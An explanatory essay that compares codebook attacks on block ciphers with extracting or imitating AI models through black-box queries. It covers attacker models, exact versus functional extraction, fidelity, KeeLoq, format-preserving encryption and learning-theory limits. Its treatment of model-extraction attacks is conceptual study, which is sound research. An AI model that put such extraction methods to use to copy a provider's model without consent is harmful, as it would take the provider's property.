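# Codebook attacks on ciphers and the copying of AI models through queries

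## Ciphers, neural networks and black-box queries

A cipher is a rule for scrambling messages that depends on a secret, the key. In a codebook attack, someone without the key gets the cipher to encrypt inputs and records each one beside its output. If the table comes to hold every possible input, the attacker can encrypt and decrypt as well as anyone who has the key. Many AI models can be queried in a similar way. A company runs the model on its own computers and keeps secret the numbers that determine its behaviour, while customers send inputs and receive answers. Can a record of those inputs and answers replace the model, as a complete codebook replaces the key?

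Much depends on what counts as a replacement. Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have developed separate vocabularies for this, which only partly overlap.

### Ciphers and what an attacker can see

Cryptographers call the readable message the plaintext and its scrambled form the ciphertext. *Block Ciphers* (Knudsen, 1994) introduces the subject with the cipher that Julius Caesar is believed to have used, which shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, so that A becomes D and B becomes E. The rule is the shift and the key is the number 3.

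*Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996) defines a block cipher as a function E(P, K) that takes an n-bit plaintext block P and a key K and gives an n-bit ciphertext block. For any fixed key the function must be reversible, so no two plaintext blocks can share a ciphertext block. Each key therefore reshuffles the 2ⁿ possible blocks. With n = 3 there are eight blocks, from 000 to 111, and 8! = 40,320 possible reshufflings. Real ciphers use much longer blocks, and their keys select only a tiny share of the possible reshufflings.

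An ordinary block cipher is also deterministic, so the same block under the same key always gives the same result. Menezes and colleagues contrast this with randomized encryption, in which each plaintext has a set of eligible ciphertexts and a random source picks one each time. A table with one ciphertext per plaintext would record only part of such a system, and the same problem arises with language models.

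Analysts normally assume that the attacker knows every detail of the cipher except the key. This is Kerckhoffs' assumption. They then grade attacks by what else the attacker has:

- In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has intercepted scrambled messages and nothing more.
- In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some plaintexts with their ciphertexts, but did not pick them.
- In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the plaintexts and sees their encryptions under the fixed secret key.
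- In an adaptive chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can pick each new plaintext after studying the earlier results.

An attacker who has only ciphertext from Caesar's cipher must try shifts until readable text appears, while one who also knows that A encrypts to D can work out the key immediately. Cryptographers usually require modern ciphers to resist chosen-plaintext attacks, even where nobody could carry one out in practice, because a cipher that resists them also resists the weaker attacks.

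Anyone with an account on an AI service is in the position of an adaptive attacker, because they can read one answer before composing the next input. A query is one input together with its answer, and researchers call the hidden system a black box or an oracle. Menezes and colleagues point out that someone attacking a cipher cannot produce these pairs alone. More computers speed up the analysis of pairs the attacker already has, but new pairs can come only from the system that holds the key. The same is true of a model whose provider limits how many inputs it will answer.

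### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function made of many small units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total before passing the result to the next layer (Aalto University, *Basics of neural networks*). The most studied activation function in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged.

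For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1 computes 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 from inputs of 3 and 2, and outputs 5. Inputs of 1 and 5 give 2 − 5 + 1 = −2, and because this is negative, the unit outputs 0.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, write a whole layer in one line:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W⁽ˡ⁾ is the grid of weights and b⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of biases. The network's input is h⁽⁰⁾, and the last layer omits the ReLU. If every layer omitted it, stacking layers would gain nothing, because their multiplications and additions could be combined into a single layer. The ReLU puts a crease in the function wherever a unit's total crosses zero, so the graph of the network's output is a surface made of flat pieces that meet at the creases.

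A network's architecture is the number of layers it has and the number of units in each. Its parameters are its weights and biases. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses the shorthand 10-20-5 for a network with ten inputs, one layer of 20 units and five outputs. That network has 325 parameters (300 weights and 25 biases), while the language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion.

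A training program sets these numbers. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The starting values and the order of the examples are random, so two runs with the same architecture and data end with different weights. Carlini and colleagues treat the trained weights as the counterpart of a cipher's key. They also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, much as Kerckhoffs' assumption is that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. The analogy is imperfect because a block cipher must be reversible, whereas a network that sorts photographs outputs "cat" for an enormous number of different pictures.

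A sorting network of that kind, a classifier, first computes one raw score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities: raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of them all. The provider decides how much of this to release. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of detail:

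1. the top label only
2. the top label and its score
3. the scores of the k highest labels
4. the scores of all labels
5. the logits

The top label alone is called a hard label. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as the position of the largest logit in the list, with ties going to the earlier position.

Under the definition in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, logits of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give the hard label "cat", and so do logits of 20 and 10. More generally, Ito and colleagues point out that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no label. Someone who receives only hard labels therefore cannot tell apart networks whose logits differ only in these ways. Of the five levels, the logits leak the most information and the hard label the least,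 according to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024).

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly correspond to words, but a 12-word German title in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) comes to 27 tokens.

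The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". Suppose the vocabulary had only four words, and the network gave "all" the logit 1.2 and the other three words 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Raising e to these powers gives about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to 7.49. The probability of "all" is therefore 3.32 / 7.49, or 0.44. A program draws one word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

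A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. Jurafsky and Martin give these probabilities for the four words:

| Next word | Logit | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
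| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As the temperature falls towards zero, the model comes closer to always choosing the most likely token, which the textbook calls greedy decoding. In principle, greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model given the same text always continues it in the same way. At ordinary temperatures, an answer is one of many the model could have produced, much as in randomized encryption. A table with one answer per question would therefore hold samples of the model's behaviour. Recording the behaviour itself would require the probabilities, which a provider may withhold.

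An attacker who queries a language model generally chooses only part of the input, which corresponds to the plaintext of a cipher. The rest is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator silently places before the user's text. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long.

### Four things an attacker might obtain

The most literal copy an attacker can make of a cipher is a complete codebook, a table that lists every possible input with its output. For a cipher with n-bit blocks, the table has 2ⁿ rows. It works for only one key. An attacker can use it without understanding how the cipher works.

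An attacker might instead obtain the secret itself. For a cipher this is the key, and Menezes and colleagues call a cipher "totally broken" once someone can find it. For a neural network the secret is the weights, but different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Doubling the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves every output of the network unchanged, as does swapping two units in the same layer along with their connections. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify one particular set of weights from inputs and outputs alone. An attacker can at best find one of the sets that produce identical behaviour, so exact extraction is usefully defined as recovering the weights up to changes of this kind.

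A copy can also match the original on all or nearly all inputs, regardless of its internal workings. For ciphers, Jakobsen and Knudsen (2001), in *Attacks on Block Ciphers of Low Algebraic Degree*, use "global deduction" for a procedure that encrypts any plaintext correctly without the key, and "instance deduction" for one that works only for a subset of plaintexts. By these definitions, a complete codebook is a global deduction and a partly filled one is an instance deduction. For neural networks, Jagielski and colleagues use "functionally equivalent extraction" for making a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input.

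The loosest goal is an imitation model, a separate model trained on the original's answers until it does the same job about as well. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, whether or not the original's owner has agreed to it. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "functionality extraction" for attacks that try to replicate a language model's capabilities through queries. This goal has no real counterpart among ciphers. A procedure that produced roughly the right ciphertext would be useless, since the recipient would decrypt it to nonsense. But an imitation model's translation or computer program can differ from the original model's version in every line and still be just as good.

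### How close is a copy?

For copies that are supposed to match, Carlini and colleagues give a definition with two tolerances. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr<sub>x∈S</sub> [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

For an input x picked at random from S, the two outputs will differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Epsilon (ε) is the largest gap in the output that still counts as a match. Delta (δ) is the share of inputs on which the copy may differ from the original by more than ε.

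Suppose S contains 1,000 equally likely inputs. The copy's output is within 0.01 of the original's on 998 of them and differs by 0.3 on the other two. The models are then (0.01, 0.002)-functionally equivalent on S. They are also (0.3, 0)-functionally equivalent, because the outputs never differ by more than 0.3. A perfect copy would be (0, 0)-functionally equivalent.

The choice of S, the set of inputs on which the models are compared, matters as much as the two tolerances. A copy can agree with the original on ordinary photographs but disagree on random noise, so agreement measured on one is little evidence of agreement on the other. When only hard labels are available, there is no numerical gap between outputs to measure, so Ito and colleagues count matching labels. They call two classifiers ε-functionally equivalent if their labels agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a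 stated distribution. Their ε limits the share of inputs on which the labels may differ, so it corresponds to Carlini and colleagues' δ.

Fidelity is the more general name for how often a copy gives the same answer as the original, while task accuracy is how often the copy is right. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes the two by their benchmark, which is the original model's answers for fidelity and the true answers for accuracy. The two measures would be equal if the original never made a mistake.

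If the original model labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, a copy that repeats all its answers, including the ten errors, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A model that labels every picture correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 90%. A third model that also labels 90 correctly, but gets ten different pictures wrong, has the same accuracy as the original and disagrees with it on 20 pictures.

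The measure that matters to an attacker depends on their purpose. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the job and has no reason to reproduce the original's errors. Someone doing reconnaissance needs the copy to include those errors, because they want to study it in private and later attack the original, for instance by finding slightly altered images that the original will mislabel.

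*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) also reports capability and fidelity separately for language models. Fidelity is harder to measure for free text than for labels, because two answers can have the same meaning but use almost entirely different words. The original model may not always give the same answer to the same prompt at ordinary temperatures, either. A fair test would therefore compare how often the copy agrees with the original to how often the original repeats its own answers.

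## How a codebook captures a cipher, and where codebooks have worked

### A three-bit cipher by hand

Suppose a cipher has 3-bit blocks, and an attacker without the key can make it encrypt any block. The attacker submits all eight possible blocks in order and writes down each output. The last column below shows how many complete input-output tables still fit the outputs recorded so far.

| Query | Input | Output | Tables that still fit |
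|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 101 | 5,040 |
| 2 | 001 | 010 | 720 |
| 3 | 010 | 111 | 120 |
| 4 | 011 | 000 | 24 |
| 5 | 100 | 110 | 6 |
| 6 | 101 | 001 | 2 |
| 7 | 110 | 100 | 1 |
| none needed | 111 | 011 | 1 |

Before the first query, the cipher could be any of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of the eight blocks. The first answer fixes one row and leaves 7! = 5,040 ways to fill in the others. After seven answers, 011 is the only output that has not appeared. Two inputs cannot share an output, so 111 must encrypt to 011, and the attacker can fill in the last row without an eighth query. To decrypt, the attacker reads the table from right to left.

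A codebook attack doesn't depend on a flaw in the cipher. Menezes and colleagues give the general rule that 2ⁿ different pairs fully characterise an n-bit cipher under one key. They also describe trying all 2ᵏ values of a k-bit key, which likewise always works in principle.

Unlike a codebook attack, which needs every pair but almost no computing, trying every key takes a lot of computing but very few pairs. If the 3-bit cipher had a 6-bit key, it could produce at most 64 of the 40,320 tables. Assuming those 64 look like random picks, a first pair would leave about nine of them, a second about two, and a third usually just one. With the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used block cipher, one or two pairs may be enough to recognise the right key, as Dworkin and Mouha (2025) point out in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, but there are at least 2¹²⁸ keys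 to try.

The finished rows of a codebook give almost no help with the missing ones. After six queries in the example, the attacker knows that 110 and 111 encrypt to 100 and 011, but not which goes with which. Designers aim for this. Menezes and colleagues describe it as an accepted principle that encryption under a random key should look like a randomly chosen reshuffling. In *Algebraic and Slide Attacks on KeeLoq*, Courtois, Bard and Wagner (2008) mention a security model in which the attacker has every row except two and must work out the missing outputs, which can be very hard.

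### Choosing inputs or waiting for them

Biryukov (2011), in the encyclopedia entry *Codebook Attack*, defines the codebook attack as a known-plaintext attack, which means the attacker cannot choose the inputs. Many of the pairs such an attacker collects are therefore ones they already have. An attacker who can choose inputs avoids these repeats.

With 16-bit blocks there are 65,536 rows, so an attacker who chooses inputs needs at most 65,536 queries. Now suppose that the plaintexts arrive at random, each block equally likely. When m of the N rows are still empty, the next plaintext fills one of them with probability m/N, so the attacker waits for N/m plaintexts on average. Adding up these waits for every row gives the expected total:

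N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For N = 65,536 this comes to about 765,000, nearly twelve times as many. Most of the extra waiting comes near the end. The first 90% of the table takes about 151,000 random plaintexts, and the last 10% takes about 614,000. The last row alone takes 65,536 of these, but the attacker can skip that wait by filling in the row by elimination.

A codebook is harder to complete from real messages than from random ones. Courtois and colleagues point out that some plaintexts may never occur, because of padding or because a value will only come into use later. An attacker might collect 60% of the pairs and have no prospect of getting the rest. The missing pairs may also be the valuable ones. Courtois and colleagues give the example of a small-block cipher that replaces names in a medical or financial database, where the attacker may care about only a few records.

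Block length matters far more than how the attacker gets the pairs, because each added bit doubles the number of rows in the codebook. The sizes below are for a codebook that stores only the outputs, in input order.

| Block length | Rows | Size of the table | Time to fill at a billion rows a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 131 kilobytes | less than 0.1 milliseconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 17 gigabytes | 4.3 seconds |
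| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 148 million terabytes | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A complete codebook for a cipher with 32-bit blocks fits on an ordinary computer. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government published in 1975, has 64-bit blocks. AES has 128-bit blocks, so its complete codebook is too large for anyone ever to store.

### Electronic-codebook mode and randomised encryption

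Most messages are longer than one block, so a cipher needs a rule for encrypting multiple blocks, called a mode of operation. The simplest mode, electronic codebook (ECB), cuts the message into blocks and encrypts each one separately. An attacker with a table of single blocks can therefore use it to decrypt messages of any length.

ECB also leaks information to people who have no table. Identical plaintext blocks give identical ciphertext blocks, so patterns in the message remain visible. Rearranging the ciphertext blocks rearranges the plaintext in the same way. Biryukov describes attackers replacing blocks in a conversation, or assembling new messages from blocks they have collected. Menezes and colleagues recommend against using ECB for messages longer than one block, or with a key that encrypts more than one message.

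Cipher-block chaining, or CBC, makes each block depend on the ones before it. The sender combines each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

c<sub>j</sub> = E(x<sub>j</sub> ⊕ c<sub>j−1</sub>)

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the plaintext block, c<sub>j</sub> is the ciphertext block, and ⊕ is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies a starting value, c₀, and sends it with the message.

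The 3-bit cipher from the start of this section shows the difference. In ECB, the message 000 000 becomes 101 101, which reveals that the message repeats itself. In CBC with the starting value 010, the first block becomes E(010) = 111 and the second becomes E(111) = 011. With the starting value 100, the same message becomes 110 100. If the sender picks a new starting value at random each time, a list of messages and their ciphertexts is of little use, because the next encryption of the same message will probably be different.

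CBC with random starting values is a form of randomised encryption, in which each plaintext has a set of possible ciphertexts. As Menezes and colleagues point out, the sets for different plaintexts cannot overlap, or the recipient could not decrypt. The drawback is that ciphertexts must therefore be longer than plaintexts.

How much protection this gives depends on how many ciphertexts each plaintext can have. If each had only four, an attacker could repeat every query until all four turned up. With a random 128-bit starting value, each message has about 2¹²⁸ ciphertexts, and the attacker will almost never see the same one twice.

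Block length still matters when encryption is randomised. The recipient of a CBC message decrypts each ciphertext block and then undoes the XOR with the previous ciphertext block. The ciphertext blocks and the starting value are all sent in the open, so someone with a complete codebook for the underlying cipher could decrypt the message too. A long block is the only defence against such a codebook, although randomisation does defeat a table of whole messages.

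### Security under chosen-plaintext attack

Cryptographers have a formal test for whether an encryption scheme withstands an attacker who chooses the plaintexts. Corrigan-Gibbs (2025), in *Symmetric Encryption*, a set of lecture notes, presents it as a game between an attacker and a challenger:

1. The challenger picks a secret key. A hidden bit b is either 0 or 1.
2. The attacker sends two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts the first if b = 0 and the second if b = 1, and returns the ciphertext.
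3. The attacker repeats step 2 as often as they like, with any messages.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

| Pr[attacker guesses 1 when b = 0] − Pr[attacker guesses 1 when b = 1] |

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A scheme has indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA) if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage.

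Every deterministic scheme fails IND-CPA. The attacker first sends the message A as both halves of a pair to learn its encryption, then sends A paired with a different message, B. If the encryption of A comes back again, b is 0; otherwise, b is 1. This attack requires a codebook with only one row. It works against ECB however long the blocks are, so IND-CPA is much stricter than resistance to a complete codebook.

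Even so, Corrigan-Gibbs calls it a relatively weak definition and warns against relying on it alone. Systems used in practice should meet the stronger standard of authenticated encryption, which also protects against altered or forged ciphertexts.

### Partly filled tables and the birthday bound

An attacker whose table has many gaps can still decrypt much of the traffic if the messages are repetitive. Suppose a device with a 64-bit cipher only sends 1,000 different blocks. In ECB, an attacker could decrypt everything the device transmits with a table of 1,000 rows, though a full table would have 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Menezes and colleagues write that redundant plaintexts generally reduce the number of pairs an attacker needs, provided the mode does not chain blocks. Biryukov adds that an attacker may be able to start without any plaintexts, by counting how often each ciphertext block occurs and guessing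 what the common ones mean.

Without redundancy, a partial table is much less useful. With 2³² pairs for a 64-bit cipher, the attacker's table holds about one in every 4.3 billion possible rows, and each later ciphertext block has the same chance of being in it. The attacker can expect to find one match after another 2³² blocks of traffic. For an n-bit block, Menezes and colleagues give the figure as about 2ⁿᐟ² known pairs followed by about 2ⁿᐟ² new ciphertexts.

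The number 2ⁿᐟ² comes from the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Likewise, m random blocks form roughly m²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ. Matches therefore become likely once m approaches 2ⁿᐟ², which is called the birthday bound. An attacker can look for these matches in the ciphertext alone, without any codebook entries.

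What a match reveals depends on the mode. In CBC, two equal ciphertext blocks must come from equal inputs to the cipher, so

x<sub>i</sub> ⊕ x<sub>j</sub> = c<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ c<sub>j−1</sub>

The right-hand side is ciphertext that the attacker has already seen. If the two preceding blocks were 011 and 110, their XOR is 101, and the attacker learns that the two plaintext blocks differ in their first and third bits. An attacker who knows one plaintext block can then work out the other.

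For a 64-bit cipher, 2³² blocks are only 34 gigabytes, while a complete codebook would fill 148 million terabytes. Corrigan-Gibbs describes an attack called Sweet32 that exploits matching ciphertext blocks in old internet protocols, and says it is theoretically possible with a few hundred gigabytes of encrypted traffic. The birthday bound is therefore the practical limit, which explains why engineers stopped trusting 64-bit blocks long before anyone could store a full codebook for them.

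### What the table leaves out

A complete codebook does not contain the key, and it is useless once the key changes, because a new key replaces the whole output column. If the new table behaves like a random reshuffling, it will match the old one in one row on average, whatever the block length, and the attacker will not know which row.

The key is also a far shorter description of the same function. Menezes and colleagues calculate that a key able to select any possible table for n-bit blocks would need about (n − 1.44) × 2ⁿ bits. For 32-bit blocks that is 131 billion bits, or about 16 gigabytes, nearly as long as the codebook. A practical cipher can use a key of 64 or 128 bits because it uses only a tiny fraction of the possible tables.

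Courtois and colleagues ask why an attacker with the whole codebook would still want the key. One reason is that manufacturers often derive the keys of individual devices from a single master key. One device's key can therefore lead to the master key and then to every other device, while its codebook covers only that device. Another reason is that a codebook collected in the field may contain errors from transmission faults, another system nearby, or dummy messages sent by a defender. With the key, an attacker can check which pairs are genuine.

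Unlike a codebook, a type of table that Martin Hellman described in 1980 does lead to the key. In its simplest form, the attacker fixes one plaintext, encrypts it on their own computers under every possible key, and files each key under the resulting ciphertext. If a victim later encrypts the same plaintext, the attacker looks up the ciphertext and finds the key. Each row stands for a key rather than a plaintext, so the attacker can build the table in advance without any queries and reuse it against every new victim.

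A table of all keys would usually be too large, so Hellman arranged the keys in long chains and stored only the ends, recomputing the rest of a chain when needed. For N possible keys, storage and later computation both fall to roughly N<sup>2/3</sup>, after a one-time preparation of about N steps. This time-memory trade-off needs hardly any data from the victim, but it helps only against ciphers with fairly short keys.

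### The planted message before Midway

The best-known chosen plaintext filled in one entry of a codebook. In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers could read part of the Japanese navy's main code, which they called JN-25. They learned that a large attack was coming on a place the Japanese called "AF". According to the NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021), the analysts at Pearl Harbor believed AF was Midway Island, while others suggested Samoa, Hawaii or the US west coast.

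According to Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Jasper Holmes, one of the analysts, then proposed that Midway send a false report about its supply of fresh water. The order went to the island by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, and Midway sent the report by radio, unencoded. A Japanese listening post picked it up and passed it to Tokyo in code. On 22 May, the US Navy's station in Melbourne published a translation of the Japanese message, in which AF's air unit reported that "at the present time we have only enough water for two weeks".

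Parker searched the Pacific Fleet commander's message files and war diary and found no trace of the order to Midway. In 1993 he wrote that no direct evidence of the episode existed. Donald Showers, a retired rear admiral, then wrote to tell him that he had been sitting at the next desk when Holmes made the suggestion. The Melbourne translation survives, and the translators there evidently did not know about the trick, because they asked Hawaii to check whether Midway's message was authentic.

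The analysts had identified AF as Midway as early as March, so the planted message confirmed an entry they had guessed. The message worked because the Japanese always used "AF" for the same place. Courtois and colleagues cite the episode as an example of having the right codebook entry but needing to confirm it, although they call the cipher Purple, which was a different Japanese system.

### KeeLoq

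KeeLoq, a cipher for remote car keys and alarms, has a 64-bit key and blocks of only 32 bits. Courtois and colleagues list Chrysler, Fiat, Honda, Toyota and Volkswagen among the manufacturers that use it. Indesteege, Keller and colleagues (2008) were more cautious in *A Practical Attack on KeeLoq*, because they found no carmaker willing to disclose which ciphers it used.

Courtois and colleagues calculate that the complete codebook takes up 16 gigabytes, which a high-end PC could hold in memory in 2008. Collecting it is harder. In one of KeeLoq's protocols, the car sends the key a random 32-bit challenge, and the key sends back the encrypted challenge. The key doesn't verify that the challenge comes from the car, so an attacker within range can choose the plaintexts. Indesteege and colleagues report that gathering 2¹⁶ pairs took 65 or 98 minutes, depending on the device. At that speed, gathering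 all 2³² pairs would take about 8 or 12 years. In another protocol, 16 of the 32 bits are fixed, so an attacker can never get more than 2¹⁶ pairs.

Researchers broke KeeLoq by using a small part of the codebook and a weakness in the cipher's structure. KeeLoq puts each block through 528 simple rounds. The key bits repeat every 64 rounds, so most of the cipher is the same 64-round step performed eight times. Indesteege and colleagues looked for a pair of plaintexts in which one such step turns the first into the second. This pair lets an analyst attack 64 rounds at a time instead of all 528. By the birthday paradox, a random set of 2¹⁶ plaintexts has a 63% chance of containing at least one such pair.

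Their attack found the key in 7.8 days on 64 processor cores, or in 3.4 days if the attacker could choose the plaintexts. They estimated that €10,000 worth of computers would find it in about two days. They also showed that, with one of the two suggested ways of deriving keys, an attacker who has a single car's key can work out the manufacturer's master secret.

The published attacks make very different demands on the attacker:

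| Method | Pairs from the device | Computation (in KeeLoq encryptions) | Memory | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete codebook | 2³² | almost none | 16 GB | encryption and decryption under one key |
| Codebook plus structural weakness (Courtois and colleagues) | 2³² | about 2²⁸ | 16 GB | the key, for 30% of keys |
| Partial codebook plus structural weakness (Indesteege and colleagues) | 2¹⁶ | 2⁴⁴·⁵ | 3 MB | the key, with 63% probability |
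| Hellman's trade-off | 2 | 2⁴²·⁷, after preparation | 100 TB | the key |

The trade-off needs two plaintext-ciphertext pairs because a single 32-bit ciphertext is consistent with about 2³² of the 2⁶⁴ keys. Courtois and colleagues found it hard to imagine a hacker patient enough to collect the whole codebook. KeeLoq's short block made a complete codebook possible in principle, but the practical break used one pair in every 65,536 and depended on the cipher's internal structure.

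### Encrypting short numbers

Some databases can store only data in a fixed format. A field for a US Social Security number, for instance, accepts nine digits, and ordinary encryption would produce something too long. Format-preserving encryption turns the nine digits into nine other digits. But nine digits allow only a billion possible inputs, fewer than KeeLoq has, and shorter fields allow even fewer.

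The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved two methods of this kind, FF1 and FF3, in 2016. It required at least 100 possible inputs and recommended at least a million. Researchers then found attacks that work when the set of possible inputs is small. In the draft revision of the standard, SP 800-38G, Dworkin and Mouha make the million-input minimum a requirement and remove FF3, in which another researcher had found a separate weakness. They suggest that the fundamental problem is that an attacker "may plausibly compromise a significant fraction of the domain" (the set of possible inputs). That could not happen with AES itself, which has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

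A codebook of all million six-digit numbers is tiny, fitting in about three megabytes. Dworkin and Mouha estimate that the known analytic attacks on FF1 would need at least 2⁷⁷ pieces of data to recover a single message at this size, but that estimate does not apply to an attacker who can have all million numbers encrypted. The main protection against such an attacker is the tweak, an extra input that changes the table and need not be secret.

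They illustrate this with credit card numbers. Suppose a company encrypts only the middle six digits and leaves the other ten readable. In a database of 100 million cards, about 100 cards will share any given middle six digits. Without a varying tweak, all 100 get the same ciphertext, so someone who learns the middle digits of one card learns them for the rest. If the company uses the other ten digits as the tweak, each combination of those digits has its own table, and a row from one table doesn't help decrypt cards that use another.

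NIST published this second draft in February 2025 and took comments until April. NIST's document history for Dworkin and Mouha's revision ends with that draft. In January 2026, *Advances in NIST Symmetric-Key Standards* (Sönmez Turan, 2026) still listed both FF1 and FF3 under the existing standard.

### A wider block for AES

AES blocks are long enough to rule out a codebook, but the birthday bound is starting to matter for AES. Corrigan-Gibbs warns against using one AES key anywhere near 2⁶⁴ times in systems that treat the cipher as a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no efficient observer can tell from a random one. That many blocks would hold about 295 million terabytes, far more than most users will encrypt under one key. The safe limit is lower, though, because an attacker's chance of finding a match grows well before that point.

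Because of the volume of data that organisations now encrypt, NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2024) proposed a second version of AES, with 256-bit blocks. AES comes from the Rijndael family of ciphers, which already includes a version with blocks of that size, Rijndael-256. Ayalneh, Hlayhel and colleagues (2026) estimate that the larger block allows about 2¹²⁸ blocks to be encrypted under one key. Sönmez Turan stresses that the wider version will complement AES, not replace it.

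The standard was still unfinished in 2026. NIST had hoped to develop a draft during 2025. In January 2026, Sönmez Turan described a plan to add Rijndael-256 to the official AES standard, FIPS 197. By June, NIST was seeking comments on a mode of operation for it, but still referred to the cipher as one the agency had proposed (*Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026). In August, Eum, Song and colleagues wrote in *Adapting AES-Oriented Optimizations to Rijndael-256* (2026) that the discussions were ongoing.

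Attacks that exploit the structure of AES also remain far from practical. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had found an improved attack on AES reduced to 7 rounds. The full cipher has 10, 12 or 14. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts under one key, which is about one eight-millionth of the complete codebook but still too much data to collect. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithm, so the announcement gives no specific information about codebooks.

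## What proofs say about rebuilding a function from its answers

### Too many prompts for a table

Many language models have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which allows 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of exactly ten tokens. The complete codebook for a cipher with 128-bit blocks has 3.4 × 10³⁸ rows, so a table of ten-token prompts would be about 300 billion times as long. Even a table of eight-token prompts would be longer than the codebook, and users often send prompts of thousands of tokens.

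Leaving out the gibberish, which makes up most of those prompts, wouldn't help an attacker much. If only 1,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10³⁰ ten-token prompts would remain. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take about 32 trillion years.

Copying a language model therefore requires working out the answers to almost all prompts from the answers to a tiny share of them. Whether that is possible depends on the kind of function that produces the answers.

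### Predicting answers from other answers

An affine function multiplies each of its d inputs by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant b. It has d + 1 unknown numbers, and someone who knows that a hidden function is affine can find them all with d + 1 queries. Setting every input to 0 returns b. Setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0 returns b plus that input's weight.

Suppose a linear function with three inputs returns 4 for (0, 0, 0), 6 for (1, 0, 0), 3 for (0, 1, 0) and 9 for (0, 0, 1). Then the constant b is 4 and the weights are 2, −1 and 5. The attacker can now predict that the function will return 20 − 20 + 150 + 4 = 154 for (10, 20, 30), and can predict its answer for every other input in the same way.

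At the other extreme is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each input by the toss of a coin. However many answers the attacker has collected, the next one is still an even bet, so only a complete table will do. A pseudorandom function is almost as bad for the attacker, even though a short key determines all its values. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant pointed this out in 1984, in the paper that founded the theory of efficient learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the argument, which runs as follows:

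1. Suppose an efficient algorithm could query any function in a pseudorandom family and then predict its values on new inputs.
2. Let the algorithm query a box that contains either a function from the family or a truly random one.
3. Check its predictions on a few fresh inputs. If nearly all are right, the box must contain a pseudorandom function, because nobody can predict a random one. If about half are right, the function is random.
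4. This check would tell pseudorandom functions from random ones, which is impossible by definition. The algorithm therefore cannot exist.

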